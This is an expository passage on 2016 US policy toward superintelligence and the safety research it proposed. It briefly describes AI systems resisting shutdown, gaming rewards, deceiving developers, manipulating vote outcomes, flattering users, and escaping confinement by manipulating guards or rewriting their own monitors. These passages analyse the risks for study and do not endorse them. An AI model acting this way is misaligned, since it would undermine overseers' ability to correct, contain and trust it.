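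It is stranger that DeepMind, which Google owned, didn't mention long-term concerns in its response to OSTP, since Bostrom had named two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the prominent experts who shared his. Sean Legassick, who submitted the response, wrote about health care, data security and fairness, supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and ended by describing AI as "a tool that we humans will design, control and direct". Bostrom thought it would take research to secure that control. Perhaps DeepMind saw no advantage in raising the subject with a government that hadn't asked about it.

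The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest scientific society in the field, did raise superintelligence, but in order to dismiss it. Its committee on government relations, working with its president, told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. The committee wrote that programs such as AlphaGo had given people the false idea that machines already had general intelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". It offered no survey to show that most researchers were sceptical. Bostrom's survey doesn't refute the claim either, since a researcher can expect machines to do most human jobs by 2050 and still doubt that they will later run the world.

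In the same answer, the committee said that research was "urgently needed" to make AI methods safer and more robust, and called for a new, funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It was particularly uneasy that AI systems can make more decisions, and make them faster, than people can follow. Financial traders were already in an arms race over speed, and the committee thought the government should consider limiting speed in some settings so that people could keep control. Elsewhere it asked for ways to keep systems that continue learning after release within safe bounds. It also said that AI must work according to values "aligned with prospective human users and society", and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build those values in.

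Much of this overlaps with what Bostrom wanted. The main disagreement is over the committee's statement that losing control of an AI system "is no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. If that is true, engineers can borrow most of what they need from aviation and nuclear power. Bostrom's interruptibility problem is a reason to doubt the comparison, because a program that learns to maximise its reward might gain by stopping people from turning it off, while an ordinary autopilot would not. AAAI's position made sense for the systems its members were building, and it let them ask for safety funding without endorsing a theory they found far-fetched.

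The society's phrase "AI safety engineering" also appears in recommendation 19 of the policy report, without the funding.

### Warnings against alarm

Other respondents mainly wanted the government to calm public fears about AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, asked OSTP to help dispel "prevalent alarmist myths", including the ideas that AI would raise unemployment and wipe out humanity. Joshua New, its policy analyst, told FedScoop that "destigmatizing" AI was the most important thing the government could do.

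The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told OSTP that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, with wills of their own. It said AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". But the researchers were not worried about sentience. In his response, as quoted by MIRI, Soares wrote that their concern had little to do with films in which software wakes up and rebels. They worried that a machine might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not the ones people had in mind.

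Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo made a more careful version of the Chamber's case to OSTP. They argued that the word "autonomous" misleads the public because it suggests a machine with free will and interests of its own. People may be unable to predict a robot vacuum cleaner's path, but they can be sure it won't climb the walls, because it has neither the instructions nor the parts for that. A robot that learns is also limited by its program and hardware. They added that talk about future AI tends to leave out the people who would have to decide what to fund, what to build and what to connect it to.

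The point about people is good, and it's a reason to begin safety work before they make those decisions. The point about limits is reassuring only when the limits are narrow. A program with an internet connection can do many of the things a person at a keyboard can do. And the cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward is still acting within the limits of its program.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, gave OSTP the fullest argument for leaving superintelligence out of policy. He recommended that officials avoid "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios" and that regulators hold back until some harm became realistic enough to justify acting. Nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, he wrote, so officials shouldn't talk as though it were a known one. If they did, they would invite reckless rules and might lose the benefits of a technology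 that was already useful. (He opened with the line about advanced technology being indistinguishable from magic and credited it to Isaac Asimov. It is Arthur C. Clarke's. Another respondent had told OSTP to use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Asimov's, so the mistakes cancel out.)

Hagemann was right that officials who talk about the Terminator are unlikely to write good rules. But a risk that nobody has quantified may still be large, and his plan to wait until the harm looks realistic works only if there is still enough time to act. He believed there would be, because he thought general AI was unlikely in the near term and many of the most serious concerns were "likely many decades out".

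Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, criticized the media for giving too much space to "celebrity non-experts". He said that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. In the extract MIRI chose, he also argued that hype is a safety risk, because people who overestimate AI may use it carelessly where it will fail and hurt someone. He expected disappointment to lead to a backlash against research. Moore had expressed a similar fear in Pittsburgh.

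None of these comments opposed safety research. The Chamber of Commerce asked OSTP for government support of "basic research into safety and bias questions", and Hagemann approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best way to manage powerful technology is to speed up research on AI safety. The Chamber and Hagemann may well have had different research in mind from Bostrom's. Still, the responses contained very few objections to including safety in a research plan.

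### The consensus on regulation

Felten and Lyons said little in their White House announcement about what people had written. They thanked a "range of stakeholders", listed as individuals, academics and researchers, nonprofit organisations and industry, and pointed readers to their post on Medium, a blogging site. The National Science and Technology Council later cited that post in the policy report for the main conclusion it drew from the comments, a "general consensus" that sweeping rules for AI research or its use would be "inadvisable at this time". According to the Council, commenters thought existing regulations had the right goals and structure, and wanted agencies to adapt them where necessary, for example by changing vehicle safety rules to allow for self-driving cars. The Council did not say how many commenters held this view.

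Most of the organisations advised OSTP against broad regulation of AI, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Niskanen Center, the software industry's trade association and Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, doubted that even well-designed rules could keep up with the technology, and AAAI opposed blanket laws for the whole field. Bostrom and Soares agreed with these organisations about regulation but disagreed with them about nearly everything else. Some of the most worried commenters shared the consensus on regulation, so we can infer very little from it about how worried the commenters were.

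A few respondents did want new rules, some of them strict. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan sent OSTP a story set in 2032, in which a social media company tells an AI system to maximise its profits. The system finds that profits are 0.6 per cent higher when one party holds the presidency. It also finds that it can change some votes by showing the other party's supporters more posts from friends who support the first, and it does this in five swing states. Toyama wanted the government to license and oversee the riskiest systems, whether or not anyone called them AI. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system, and he wanted research on detecting undisclosed systems. Boeing also suggested licensing AI systems the way states license drivers.

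The responses are a poor guide to what Americans in general thought. Answering was voluntary, and the people who did so had heard about the request within 25 days and had a reason to write. Many of them wanted something: the radiologists wanted grants, the lobbyists fewer rules, and the safety institutes money for their own field. The collection was also small compared with the 10,068 comments NITRD posted after the government asked for views on its AI Action Plan in 2025.

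The 161 responses also represent fewer than 161 independent opinions. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute each responded twice, three parts of Alphabet responded separately, and OSTP published one student's paragraph as two responses. Some wording also recurs across organisations. Mallah and Soares both hoped that AI developers would cooperate "perhaps through multinational and multicorporate collaborations", and Engine and the Chamber of Commerce both told the White House that existing laws already left AI "well covered".

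## The policy report's case for setting superintelligence aside

The public comments had given the White House an easy way out. People who feared superintelligence and people who scoffed at it had mostly advised against broad regulation, so the drafters of the policy report could have declined to regulate without saying who was right about the danger. They took a position on the danger anyway. In five paragraphs near the start of the report, the National Science and Technology Council made a case for keeping superintelligence out of current policy:

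1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The best preparation for the speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.
4. Superintelligence therefore deserves some attention, but it should not be the main driver of policy.

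The Council listed these claims without explaining how they connect. The argument depends mostly on the claim about equal policies. If it is true, officials don't need to know when General AI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. But it is believable only if there is plenty of time, because a government that expected a superintelligence in three years would do many things that a government with no such expectation would not.

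The Council's conclusion also shifts a little, from the claim that the long-term concerns should have "little impact" on current policy to the claim, a few lines later, that they should not be its "main driver". The first claim is the one that needs an argument, since hardly anybody had asked for superintelligence to be the main driver.

The Council described the fear fairly but briefly, as rapid recursive self-improvement that leaves people unable to understand or control the machines. It contrasted this with a "more positive view", held by many researchers, of AI systems that work as people's helpers and teammates and "are designed to operate safely and ethically". This is a false contrast, because Bostrom and Soares also wanted such machines, and thought that learning to design them would take a lot of research. In a footnote, the Council added that explosive growth might be impossible,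 and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. A gradual rise would give people longer to react, but the machines would still become cleverer than the people in charge of them.

### When General AI might arrive

The Council wrote in its main text that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. In the cover letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed a person's broad intelligence in the next 20 years (before October 2036). A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Experts who expected General AI by 2030, only 14 years after the report, did not share the view that it was at least decades away. The Council did not say how many such experts there were or cite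 a survey to show that there was a consensus.

Some of the Council's reasons were technical. A "broad chasm" seemed to separate the narrow AI of the day from General AI, and decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. Each application seemed to need its own methods, so engineers could not generalise a program that did one job. This was a fair description of AI in 2016 but a poor guide to the next few years, when researchers trained large models on enormous amounts of text and found that one model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer exam questions.

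The other reasons were historical. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The Council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put General AI about 20 years ahead. But the same footnote cites a study which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The report's own judgment that General AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years is such a forecast, so the record is as much a reason to distrust confident denials as confident dates.

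The failures prove little by themselves, as a crude calculation shows. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years without a success, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). In 2016 AI had existed under that name for 60 years, so the rule gives 20/81, or about one in four, for the following 20 years. This isn't a serious forecast, because the rule ignores everything people know about the technology. But an official would need further evidence to lower the estimate from one in four to "very unlikely", since the calculation already counts the 60 years without success.

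The Council did cite one survey of experts, in a later chapter on forecasting, but it weighs against the Council's case for setting superintelligence aside. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people in late 2012 and early 2013 to ask when there would be a "high-level machine intelligence", one that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

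| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
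| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The years are medians that exclude respondents who answered "never" (4 per cent for the 50 per cent date and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent date). The figures for bad outcomes are averages.

The Council reported that half of these respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, but it didn't reconcile this with its cover letter. Drawing a straight line between the median dates for a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance gives about a 41 per cent chance by 2036, or about 28 per cent for the most-cited authors. The straight line is an assumption, and a machine that can do most jobs is a slightly lower bar than one that can match people at every cognitive task. Even so, "very unlikely" is hard to justify from these numbers.

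There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees presumably thought such intelligence was possible. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer, calling it a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether sceptics had stayed away, but only three responded, too few to settle the question. They said they were measuring perceptions, not making well-founded predictions.

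Other surveys made the Council's caution look more normal. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who later opened the Seattle workshop, polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 80 who answered, more than nine in ten thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come. The results are hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence and they asked about machines that can do most jobs. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported that machine learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. It was reasonable to call human-level machine intelligence "unlikely" within 20 years, but the Council's "very unlikely" lacked support. The White House's report on jobs, whose cover letter Holdren and Smith signed in December, contains almost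 the same sentence without "very".

Half of the 20 years have passed, and the forecast now looks much less plausible. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that AI models can find unknown software vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Models of this kind also do many other sorts of work. General AI in the Council's full sense may still not arrive by 2036, but it is hard to see any grounds today for calling its arrival by then very unlikely.

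The Council also left out the survey's figures on danger, which bear more directly on whether the fears were justified. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome ("existential catastrophe" in the questionnaire) and 13 per cent to one that was bad on balance. The most-cited authors gave 8 and 13 per cent, which adds up to about a one in five chance of a bad result. These are opinions about something nobody has seen, and they may be worth little, but the Council printed the same people's opinions about dates. A reader who knew only its remarks about science fiction and industry leaders would not have guessed that leading researchers thought a bad result this likely.

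### Whether the policies would be the same

The claim that the government should adopt nearly the same policies whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified is a better one, because in 2016 it was close to true. Nobody had a superintelligence to inspect, or a reliable way to recognise a system that was about to become one. Regulators would have had to guess what the technology would look like, and they would probably have guessed wrong, since the Council expected each application to go on needing its own methods. In either case, the government needed staff who understood AI, better ways to test learning systems, and better defences against hackers. The people with the most alarming views had recommended much the same measures as everyone else.

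The lists did differ in places. Mallah wanted a fixed share of AI funding for safety, and Critch wanted a theory of superintelligent machines. A government that considered superintelligence a fiction would have no use for Critch's theory. It would probably still fund AI safety, but it would spend less, and on things like self-driving cars. The Council's own proposal for research on longer-term capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed" is also much easier to defend if there is some chance that the fears are right.

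Whether the government can wait also depends on how long the safety work takes. If General AI is 30 years away and people need 10 years to learn how to control it, the government can wait 20 years and lose nothing, but if they need 40 years, it is already late. The Council estimated when General AI would come but not how long it would take to make it safe, so its estimate is a weaker reason to wait than it seems.

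Two later measures are a harder test of the Council's view that the right policies don't depend on whether the fears are justified. One is a rule that companies must report very large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models. The other is government access to a model before its release, so that officials can find out what it can do. Both would be strange for ordinary software. If they make sense only because a machine might escape its owners' control, the Council was wrong. But if they make sense because criminals or foreign governments might misuse the machine, the Council can reply that someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense could support them too.

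In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order was concerned with models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The first two examples are forms of misuse. The third is the fear that the Council thought should make almost no difference to policy, yet it was part of the order's legal definition of the models it covered. This counts somewhat against the Council's view, though the dangers of misuse might have been enough to produce the rule on their own.

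President Trump's administration revoked the rule on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), closely mirrors the old requirement but is voluntary. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model has to be before the framework covers it. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require licences.

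The executive order's stated purposes are about security. Its policy, according to the Federal Register text (2026), is to modernise information systems, harden them against "external threats", and protect American technology from theft by adversaries. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

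The 2026 order therefore supports the Council's argument. An administration that rejected the idea of overseeing AI models still wanted early access to them because it was worried about hackers. But the reason for a measure affects its details. A threshold based on cyber capabilities could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers. A check in the last month before release comes too late if the model can do damage inside the company that is training it. Officials who feared a loss of control would also ask for access before release, but they would want to test for deception and to start during training.

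None of this shows whether the claim was right in 2016. The Council limited it to the near-to-medium term without saying how long that was, and these measures came seven and ten years later. Governments' actions are also imperfect evidence of what they should have done.

### Practising on smaller risks

The Council advised preparing for superintelligence by working on security, privacy and safety, but these are not equally useful for that purpose. The security skills used to keep thieves out of computer systems would also help contain a dangerous program. Safety research on cleaning robots may partly carry over to more capable machines, as Amodei had argued in Pittsburgh. Privacy rules, such as those on who may see a patient's medical records, are worth having but would do very little about a machine that resists being switched off.

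Research on longer-term capabilities was supposed to fill that gap. Recommendation 13 comes closest to putting it into practice by asking the federal government to prioritise "basic and long-term AI research". The National Science and Technology Council argued that companies underinvest in basic research because everybody shares the benefit. It cited economic studies suggesting that the country's spending on research and development was only a quarter to a half of what would be best for growth. Aguirre had made much the same argument for safety research in his comment to OSTP, but the Council didn't apply it to safety. In recommendation 13, "long-term" describes research that takes a long time to produce results, so an agency could follow the recommendation by funding better speech recognition.

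That is roughly how computing researchers would have understood it. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016), a notice for the Computing Community Consortium published the day the policy report was released, listed recommendation 13 among five of particular interest to the computing field and did not mention General AI.

### Watching for General AI

The Council hedged its forecast by proposing that the government watch for signs of General AI. During the workshops and meetings, officials had asked researchers what those signs might be. Some researchers expected narrow systems to gradually take on broader and less structured tasks, and the Council suggested as a milestone a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housework. Others expected AI's separate methods to merge, so that one method could handle applications that had previously needed several. Still others expected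 progress to come from solving specific technical problems. They most often named transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned from one task to learn another. The Council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The merging of methods and transfer learning turned out to be good signs to watch for. Large language models now do many jobs that used to need separate techniques, and an ordinary chatbot can translate Chinese and write a Russian poem. Housework is a worse sign because it requires dexterity as well as capable software, so software might do most office work before any robot can reliably clean a bathroom.

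Three recommendations followed from these answers. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee that drafted the report should monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, update the list of milestones as experts changed their minds, and consider informing the public. Under Recommendation 11, the government should watch for the same milestones in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon. The Council also suggested repeating surveys of experts often enough to notice changes, running prediction markets, in which people bet money on their forecasts, and looking for trends in patents and publications.

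Watching for milestones was sensible as far as it went, but the Council did not say what should happen when one arrived. It set no point at which superintelligence would start to matter for policy, and gave no agency the job of planning for it. The arrangements were also fragile. The subcommittee's charter had less than ten months left when the Council asked it to watch for something supposedly decades away. The Council also noted that commercial laboratories still published their findings regularly, but that competition might make them more secretive. The companies closest to General AI would then have the most to hide, and recommendation 12 placed no obligation on them. The 2023 reporting rule was in effect a compulsory version of that recommendation.

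Obama explained the reasoning for this kind of monitoring in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted when the report came out. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

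Waiting for warning signs works if they come decades ahead. Müller and Bostrom had asked how soon machines would greatly surpass people in most professions once they could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 75 per cent chance within 30 years and a 10 per cent chance within two. If the first unmistakable sign of General AI were its arrival, there might be only two years to prepare for machines that greatly surpass people.

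### How people received the report

MIRI called the result "very promising" and said the recommendations on General AI seemed "reasonable". It reprinted the whole passage on the subject, including the sentence about having little impact on policy. MIRI had reason to be pleased despite that sentence, because the Council's advice on research and regulation was close to what Soares had asked for. It was also excited that the White House was discussing general AI in substance at all, and hoped this would start a longer conversation among researchers.

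Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin researcher who had asked OSTP for compulsory disclosure, was less happy. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) opens with a quiz asking whether the promise of AI is comparable to the hookah, to mobile computing, or to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. The Council had written that many people compared it to mobile computing. Hibbard chose life and the brain. He suspected that OSTP privately agreed and had played it down to avoid alarming the public. He had no evidence for that, though concern about frightening the public had certainly been evident in Pittsburgh.

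Hibbard was criticising the comparison with mobile computing, not the passage on superintelligence, but his proposals are a useful counterexample to the claim that the right policies are the same either way. He repeated his call for disclosure and proposed a government effort, similar to the one that detects nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, to catch developers who hid their systems. Nobody would propose that for a technology on the level of the mobile phone, so what a government ought to do depends on how much it expects of AI.

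The computer scientist Alan Bundy took the opposite view. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, recommended the report as balanced, said it injected "a note of sanity" into the debate, and praised it because it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". In fact, the Council had discussed those concerns and argued for a conclusion. Bundy also summarised that conclusion as the immediate actions being the same whether or not the Singularity occurs, omitting the Council's "almost". He thought the Council had avoided hard questions about how to get explanations out of machine learning programs, about companies that collect personal data on a massive scale, and about a possible period of mass unemployment. He also thought a sensible debate about the Singularity was impossible unless the public understood that a program can be world-class at Go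 and unable to drive a car.

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), a group mostly at Oxford, compared the report with two others in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, one from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and one from the British House of Commons' science and technology committee. They found that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy. Their main objection to the American report was that it left too much to the market. They thought the government was trying to fit AI into existing rules and leaving industry to define what good AI would be. They also doubted that the Trump administration would carry out the report's recommendations. Their discussion of the American report does not mention superintelligence or the Council's position on it.

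In the European draft, the Parliament's committee wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of all smart robots, and perhaps compulsory insurance. As Cath and colleagues describe it, the committee was mainly worried about jobs and about who pays when a robot hurts someone. So ordinary risks can lead a legislature to quite heavy oversight even if it doesn't believe in superintelligence. This supports the Council's idea that the right policies don't depend on superintelligence, but not the particular policies it chose. The right policies might be the same either way and still be stricter than the ones in the report.

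### The report on jobs

In December the White House treated another speculative future, in which machines replace most human labour, with more care. The Executive Office of the President's report on AI and the economy did not use the terms General AI or superintelligence. Apart from the forecast in its cover letter and a remark that AI could not yet replicate "social or general intelligence", it kept to wages and employment, and cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs over the next decade or two. But it discussed the replacement of most human labour in a separate box, headed "The End of Work?", and said it had included this speculative scenario to encourage discussion. It considered most of its proposals, such as better schools and stronger unemployment insurance, important regardless of AI, much as the October policy report had argued that fears about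 superintelligence should not change policy. But the December report added that its proposals would matter more the more AI changed the economy, and it listed stronger measures to explore, including job creation programmes, if job losses went far beyond anything in economic history. The Council's October report had listed no such measures in case the fears about superintelligence proved right.

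## The research plan's passage on long-term safety

The policy report recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities but didn't specify what to research. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* gives a short answer. It has two sentences about software that can rewrite itself, and lists four things researchers should develop to keep such software safe.

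The plan has seven strategies. Strategy 1 is long-term investment in AI research, and Strategy 2 is research on how people and AI systems can work together. Strategy 3 covers ethics, law and effects on society, Strategy 4 covers safety and security, and Strategy 5 covers shared data for training and testing. Strategy 6 covers standards and benchmarks, and Strategy 7 is finding out how many AI researchers the country needs. The task force noted that the numbering does not reflect importance.

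### Strategy 4

The task force called the lack of methods for making AI systems safe and predictable "a critical gap in current AI technology". It gave four reasons why the problem is hard, crediting a Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems from the previous year.

An AI system may work in surroundings with far more possible situations than anyone can test, so a delivery robot will eventually meet something its engineers never considered, such as a street carnival. A system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways nobody predicted, which the task force called emergent behaviour. The goals in its program may differ from the ones the programmer intended, like those of the robot that tips out its dirt to collect it again. The people around it may also respond in ways that make it less safe. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, gave the example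 of airline pilots who take over from an autopilot without clearly understanding the situation. All four difficulties already affected AI systems in 2016, and an engineer could take them seriously while dismissing the idea of superintelligence.

The task force then listed five areas of research. It wanted AI systems that can explain their results, since a doctor, for example, needs reasons for a diagnosis. It noted that methods with built-in explanations are generally less accurate. It wanted systems that people could trust, which meant, among other things, that users could audit them and take back control. It asked for new methods of verification and validation, the two checks Matheny had described in Pittsburgh. It also asked for protection against attackers, who might contaminate a system's training data or wear a disguise that fools face recognition. The fifth area was long-term safety.

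The plan's pages on verification describe a program NASA developed in 2003 that learns from data what normal operation looks like and detects departures from it. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing a version on a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that amount on maintenance and delays. The task force added that systems running on their own for long periods may need to diagnose and repair themselves. Such repairs may well involve a program changing its own software, which is a mild form of the self-modification that the plan lists precautions against a page later.

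### The two sentences

The long-term safety passage is less than 100 words long. The task force began by saying that AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement, which it defined as substantial changes that software makes to itself. This is looser than the usual meaning, because software could change itself a great deal without getting any better at making further changes. The looseness does no harm, since a program that rewrites itself badly needs watching too. The task force then asked for research on four safeguards:

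- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended
- confinement strategies, which keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably survive the system's changes to itself

The task force did not say how likely self-improvement was or when to expect it, and did not use the word "superintelligence" in this passage. It also left the subject out of the plan's executive summary, where the National Science and Technology Council described the aim of Strategy 4 as AI systems that are reliable, dependable and trustworthy. The Computing Research Association's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016), a notice to its members, reprinted the summary of all seven strategies. Members would have learned of the government's interest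 in software that rewrites itself only if they read to page 30 of the plan.

### Self-monitoring

A self-monitoring architecture is software in which one part watches the rest. Suppose a parcel company has a program that plans delivery rounds and can rewrite itself to plan them better. Its designers want every parcel delivered and every driver home by six. The program rewrites itself to leave out the houses at the end of long farm tracks, because this makes the rounds much shorter. The monitor compares the new rounds with what the designers asked for, detects the missing parcels, and either restores the old version or calls an engineer.

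The monitor can only check plans against its description of the designers' goals. If the designers forgot to mention that drivers need a lunch break, it will approve rounds without one. A program that can rewrite any of its own code can also rewrite the monitor, perhaps by accident while removing code that slows it down. The monitor therefore needs protection that the rest of the program doesn't have, and NITRD's task force did not discuss how to provide it. In Strategy 3, though, the task force mentioned a related design for ethical decisions, in which a separate monitor judges what the working system does. Keeping the two separate would also help protect the monitor here.

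Developers now commonly have a second AI model monitor what an agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flag anything that looks wrong. Monitoring works less well if the agent can do the important part of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Confinement

Confinement means keeping a system where it can't affect the outside world until people have examined it. The parcel company could run each new version of its program on an isolated computer, give it last year's orders, and check the rounds it plans before letting it direct real vans.

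*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous general AI and described the main difficulty with confining it. A perfectly sealed system would be useless because nobody could observe it. Once people can see its output, it can influence them, and a very capable system that understood human psychology might manipulate its guards. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a rough consensus that outside constraints could gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence.

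They still thought cheap, easy-to-use confinement software might be worth developing. A team that built general AI unexpectedly might have invested little in security, and its system might still be limited enough for confinement to work. They recommended the software cautiously because they worried it would give people a false sense of security.

The task force sensibly asked for confinement only during evaluation, but evaluation has to end. A program that behaves well when tested on last year's orders may behave differently with real vans, particularly if it keeps rewriting itself, so somebody would have to confine and examine it again after every substantial change.

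Developers today often test AI agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what an agent can reach. They face a milder version of the problem described in the survey, because a more restrictive sandbox makes the test less like the agent's real job.

### Value learning

Sotala and Yampolskiy described a version of value learning in which the system starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much somebody wants them. As the system observes people, it looks for the function that fits them best.

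Suppose a program books train tickets for a woman and needs to find out what an hour of her time is worth to her. It considers three possibilities, $10, $30 and $60, and starts by treating them as equally likely. If an hour is worth *v* dollars to her, the program scores a journey as

*U* = −(price) − *v* × (hours)

so she should prefer a train that is an hour faster whenever it costs less than *v* dollars extra. People slip up, so the program assumes that she picks the option she really prefers nine times out of ten.

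First she pays $20 extra to save an hour. If her hour is worth $30 or $60, the chance of this choice was 0.9, and if it is worth $10, the chance was 0.1. The program uses Bayes' rule to multiply each possibility's old probability by the chance of the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. That gives 0.1/1.9, or about 5 per cent, for $10, and 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, for $30 and for $60. Next she turns down a train that would save an hour for $45, which makes $60 much less likely. Then she pays $25 to save an hour.

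| What the program has seen | $10 an hour | $30 an hour | $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| She pays $20 to save an hour | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| She refuses to pay $45 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| She pays $25 | 1% | 89% | 10% |

After three choices, the program's average estimate is 0.01 × 10 + 0.89 × 30 + 0.10 × 60, or about $33 an hour. So it will pay $28 more for a ticket that saves her an hour, but not $40 more, although she has never told it anything about her preferences.

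The program could also be quite wrong. Perhaps she refused the $45 train because it leaves from a station where someone once mugged her. None of the three possibilities allows for that, so the program attributes her refusal to the price, and it will become more confident if she keeps refusing trains from that station. Or perhaps she routinely underestimates how long the slow trains take, in which case the program will learn her mistake as a preference.

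Sotala and Yampolskiy raised deeper objections of the same kind. People's desires change over time and contradict one another, and the ticket program seems to misdescribe people by treating these contradictions as random slips. People also have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and want not to want it. Sotala and Yampolskiy still thought value learning looked like the most reliable approach in the long run, if anyone could make it work.

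Companies now train chatbots with a related method. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict those choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. The chatbot can pick up people's weaknesses along with their preferences, since people sometimes choose a flattering answer over a correct one.

### Goals that survive a rewrite

The task force's remaining request was for value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification". It wanted a mathematical proof that a system will keep the same goals after rewriting itself.

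There is a good argument that a capable system would keep its goals without any help. For example, a program whose goal is to plant as many trees as possible would judge any change to itself by how many trees would result. If it considered a rewrite that would change its goal to growing wheat, it would reject the rewrite because fewer trees would be planted. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) treated this tendency as a danger, because a system that is trying to finish its task also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a different task.

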